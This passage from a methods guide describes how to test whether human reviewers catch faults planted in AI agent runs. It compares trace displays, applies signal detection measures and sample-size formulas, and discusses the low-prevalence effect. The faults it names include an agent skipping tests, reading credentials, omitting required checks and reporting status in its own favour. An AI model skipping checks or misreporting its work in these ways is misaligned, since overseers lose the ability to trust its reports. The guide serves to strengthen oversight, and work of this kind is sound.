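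Mohammadi's results show why the sound version is necessary. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four kinds of fault, depending on the kind. It flagged the sound versions just as often, because the faults hadn't changed the reply and the model was reading the same text. When Mohammadi gave the same model all the steps and told it to check each one, it flagged every run with these faults and none of the 100 sound runs.

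If a level of the summary shows no more signs of a fault for the faulty run than for the sound one, the team should fix the summary before asking reviewers to read it. Even if the summary passes this check, reviewers may not notice the signs.

### Four displays

Every reviewer gets the instruction, the agent's closing report and one of four displays: the raw trace, the top level alone, the layered summary, or the layered summary with required opening, where the reviewer must open certain lines before approving. Reviewers don't see the changed files, because they could find the skip marker there whichever display they had.

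| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Raw trace and top level alone | What reviewers gain or lose when a short summary replaces the record |
| Top level alone and layered | The value of being able to drill down |
| Layered and layered with required opening | Whether reviewers miss faults because they don't open the right lines |
| Raw trace and layered | Whether the summary improves on the record beneath it |

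All reviewers should have the same time limit, such as 20 minutes. At 20 seconds a step, a reviewer with the raw trace can read only 60 of the 1,200 steps, so they should be able to search it, as they could at work. The two layered displays need the same search function.

The instructions should tell reviewers that some runs may contain faults, but not how many or what kind. Reviewers approve or reject each run, rate their confidence, and describe and locate any fault they find. *DiscoveryAgent* needed a rubric to match free-text findings like these to the planted errors. Whoever does the matching shouldn't know which display the reviewer used.

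### What to measure

The main measure is the detection rate for each kind of fault. A rejection should count as a detection only if the reviewer names the planted fault, since a suspicious reviewer can reject a faulty run for the wrong reason. The second measure is the false rejection rate, the share of sound runs that reviewers reject.

The software should also record the time spent, the deepest level the reviewer opened, and whether they reached the faulty step. If they reached it and still approved the run, they found the step but didn't recognize the fault. Fault C has no step to reach, so the software should instead record whether they opened the line about required checks, if the summary has one.

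Confidence on missed faults is the average confidence of reviewers who approved a faulty run. It should be lower than the average confidence of reviewers who approved a sound run.

### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. *Signal detection theory* therefore separates *sensitivity*, how well someone tells faulty runs from sound ones, from *bias*, how readily they reject a run at all. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the standard calculation. If $H$ is the share of faulty runs rejected and $F$ the share of sound runs rejected, then

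$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$. A $d'$ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of run apart. A positive $c$ means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative $c$ means they lean towards rejecting.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The corresponding $z$ values are −0.15 and −1.28, so $d' = -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13$ and $c = 0.72$. The experts could tell wrong ratings from right ones moderately well, but they were reluctant to object.

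The next table shows why a team needs both numbers. In both invented results for the layered summary, detection rises from 50% to 70%.

| Display | Faulty runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level alone | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Layered, if reviewers become more suspicious | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Layered, if reviewers see more | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

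*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of shift in bias in language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. When the recommendations came with increasingly detailed accounts of the checks behind them, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The models rejected recommendations more readily, and their false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. The study included no people, so human reviewers may react differently. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that when people decide with an AI's help, equal accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence they demand.

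The formula fails for rates of 0% and 100%, where $z$ is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) replaces these rates with $1/(2N)$ and $1-1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. The calculation also assumes that the evidence for faulty runs and the evidence for sound runs follow normal curves of equal width. That assumption can be tested with the confidence ratings, but not with approve-or-reject answers.

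### How many reviewers

Suppose the top level alone gives a detection rate of 50% and the team wants to know whether the layered summary raises it to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power*) and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of reviews of faulty runs needed for each display is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

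where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, this is $1.93^2/0.04$, or about 93. If each reviewer judges one run, four displays need 372 reviewers for the faulty runs, and as many again if half of the runs are sound. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take 388 reviews per display. So would a separate answer for each kind of fault need its own 93, and most teams will have to settle for one main comparison, chosen in advance. The comparison between the top level alone and the layered summary is the obvious choice.

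A comparison with 12 reviewers per display, each checking one faulty run, would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting this difference. Even if six of 12 found the fault with one display and 11 of 12 with the other, the result would not be statistically significant (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test). But 12 reviewers can reveal a serious failure. If none of the 12 using a display finds the skipped test, the true detection rate for that display is probably below 22%, with 95% confidence. Watching reviewers work will also show where they stop reading.

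Giving each reviewer several runs helps, but less than the number of reviews suggests, because a reviewer who is careful on one run tends to be careful on the others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two reviews by the same person and $m$ the number of faulty runs each reviewer judges with each display. If different people use each display, the number of reviewers per display is $93\,[1+(m-1)\rho]/m$. If the same people use both displays, differences in skill between reviewers cancel out and the total number of reviewers is $93\,(1-\rho)/m$. The table assumes $\rho = 0.2$.

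| Faulty runs per reviewer with each display | Different people: reviewers per display | Same people: reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 75 |
| 4 | 38 | 19 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 |

If each display has different reviewers, the number needed never falls below 19, however many runs each person judges. If the same reviewers use both displays, about 12 are enough, allowing for the fact that small groups need slightly more than the formula gives. Each reviewer would judge 16 faulty runs and, for balance, 16 sound ones. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes per agent run. At ten minutes each, 32 runs take five hours and twenty minutes per person, or twice that if everyone uses the full 20 minutes per run.

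No reviewer should see the same run twice, even in its other version, because they would remember it. Each run should therefore be shown to half of the reviewers with one display and to the rest with the other. The calculation also treats the faults as interchangeable. If the team plants only three faults, the result may depend on those three, and adding reviewers won't fix that. It is better to plant a different fault in each run and use a statistical model that allows for differences between runs as well as between people.

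### When the test is easier than the job

Planted faults can be too obvious. Mohammadi's step-checking model caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 such cases when a real model drove the agent, because the agent often stopped with a reply that read like a solution. Faults copied from the team's own past incidents are safer to test with than invented ones.

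Faults will also be far more common in the test than at work. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, an effect known as the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, there was a large shift in bias towards answering "absent" but no reliable change in sensitivity. A test in which half of the runs are faulty will therefore probably overstate the detection rate. The sensitivity measure $d'$ should carry over to real work better.

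*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured the effect of low prevalence in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in normal work, though the two settings differed in more than prevalence.

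A team can copy this method by putting planted runs into its normal review queue. Reviewers should agree beforehand to receive such runs without knowing when, and the software must stop a planted fault from reaching the real project. Testing during normal work also deals with the problem of reviewers trying harder in a test. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which are presumably rarer with a researcher in the room. The drawback is the time it takes. If 5% of the queue is faulty, a team needs 1,860 runs per display to get 93 reviews of faulty runs.

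Planted faults can also change what reviewers look for. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing known targets into a search helped people find rare targets, but mainly ones that resembled the planted ones. A queue seeded only with skipped tests may teach reviewers to look for skipped tests without helping them notice credentials reads. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned the right answer after every trial, so a team should withhold the answers until the test is over.

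### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Layered beats top level alone on detection and $d'$ | Drilling down helps reviewers see faults | Keep the layers, and check that the gain covers all three kinds of fault |
| Detection and false rejections both rise, and $d'$ doesn't | Reviewers have become more suspicious | Decide whether the extra detections are worth the extra rejections |
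| Layered is no better than top level alone, and required opening is better | Reviewers don't open the right lines | Rewrite lines that show no sign of the fault; otherwise require opening |
| Required opening doesn't help, although reviewers reached the faulty step | They didn't recognise the fault, or clicked without reading | Check the time spent on each line, then make the evidence in the trace clearer |
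| The raw trace beats the layered summary | The summary hides faults that a search would find | Add fixed searches and copy their results to the top level |
| Reviewers find bad steps but not the missing check | Nothing in the summary stands for the check | List the required checks at the top level |
| Almost everyone finds the faults with every display | The faults are too easy | Plant subtler ones and repeat the test |

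Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that reviewers became more confident when they missed faults but did not detect more of them. The same result here would be a reason not to adopt the new display, even if reviewers like it and finish sooner. The team should then look first for ticks and status labels that come from the agent's own account.

A test that finds no difference between two displays may have been too small. If reviewers find 60% of the faults with each display, and 93 reviewers use each one, the true difference could still be about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 12 reviewers per display, it could be 39 points.
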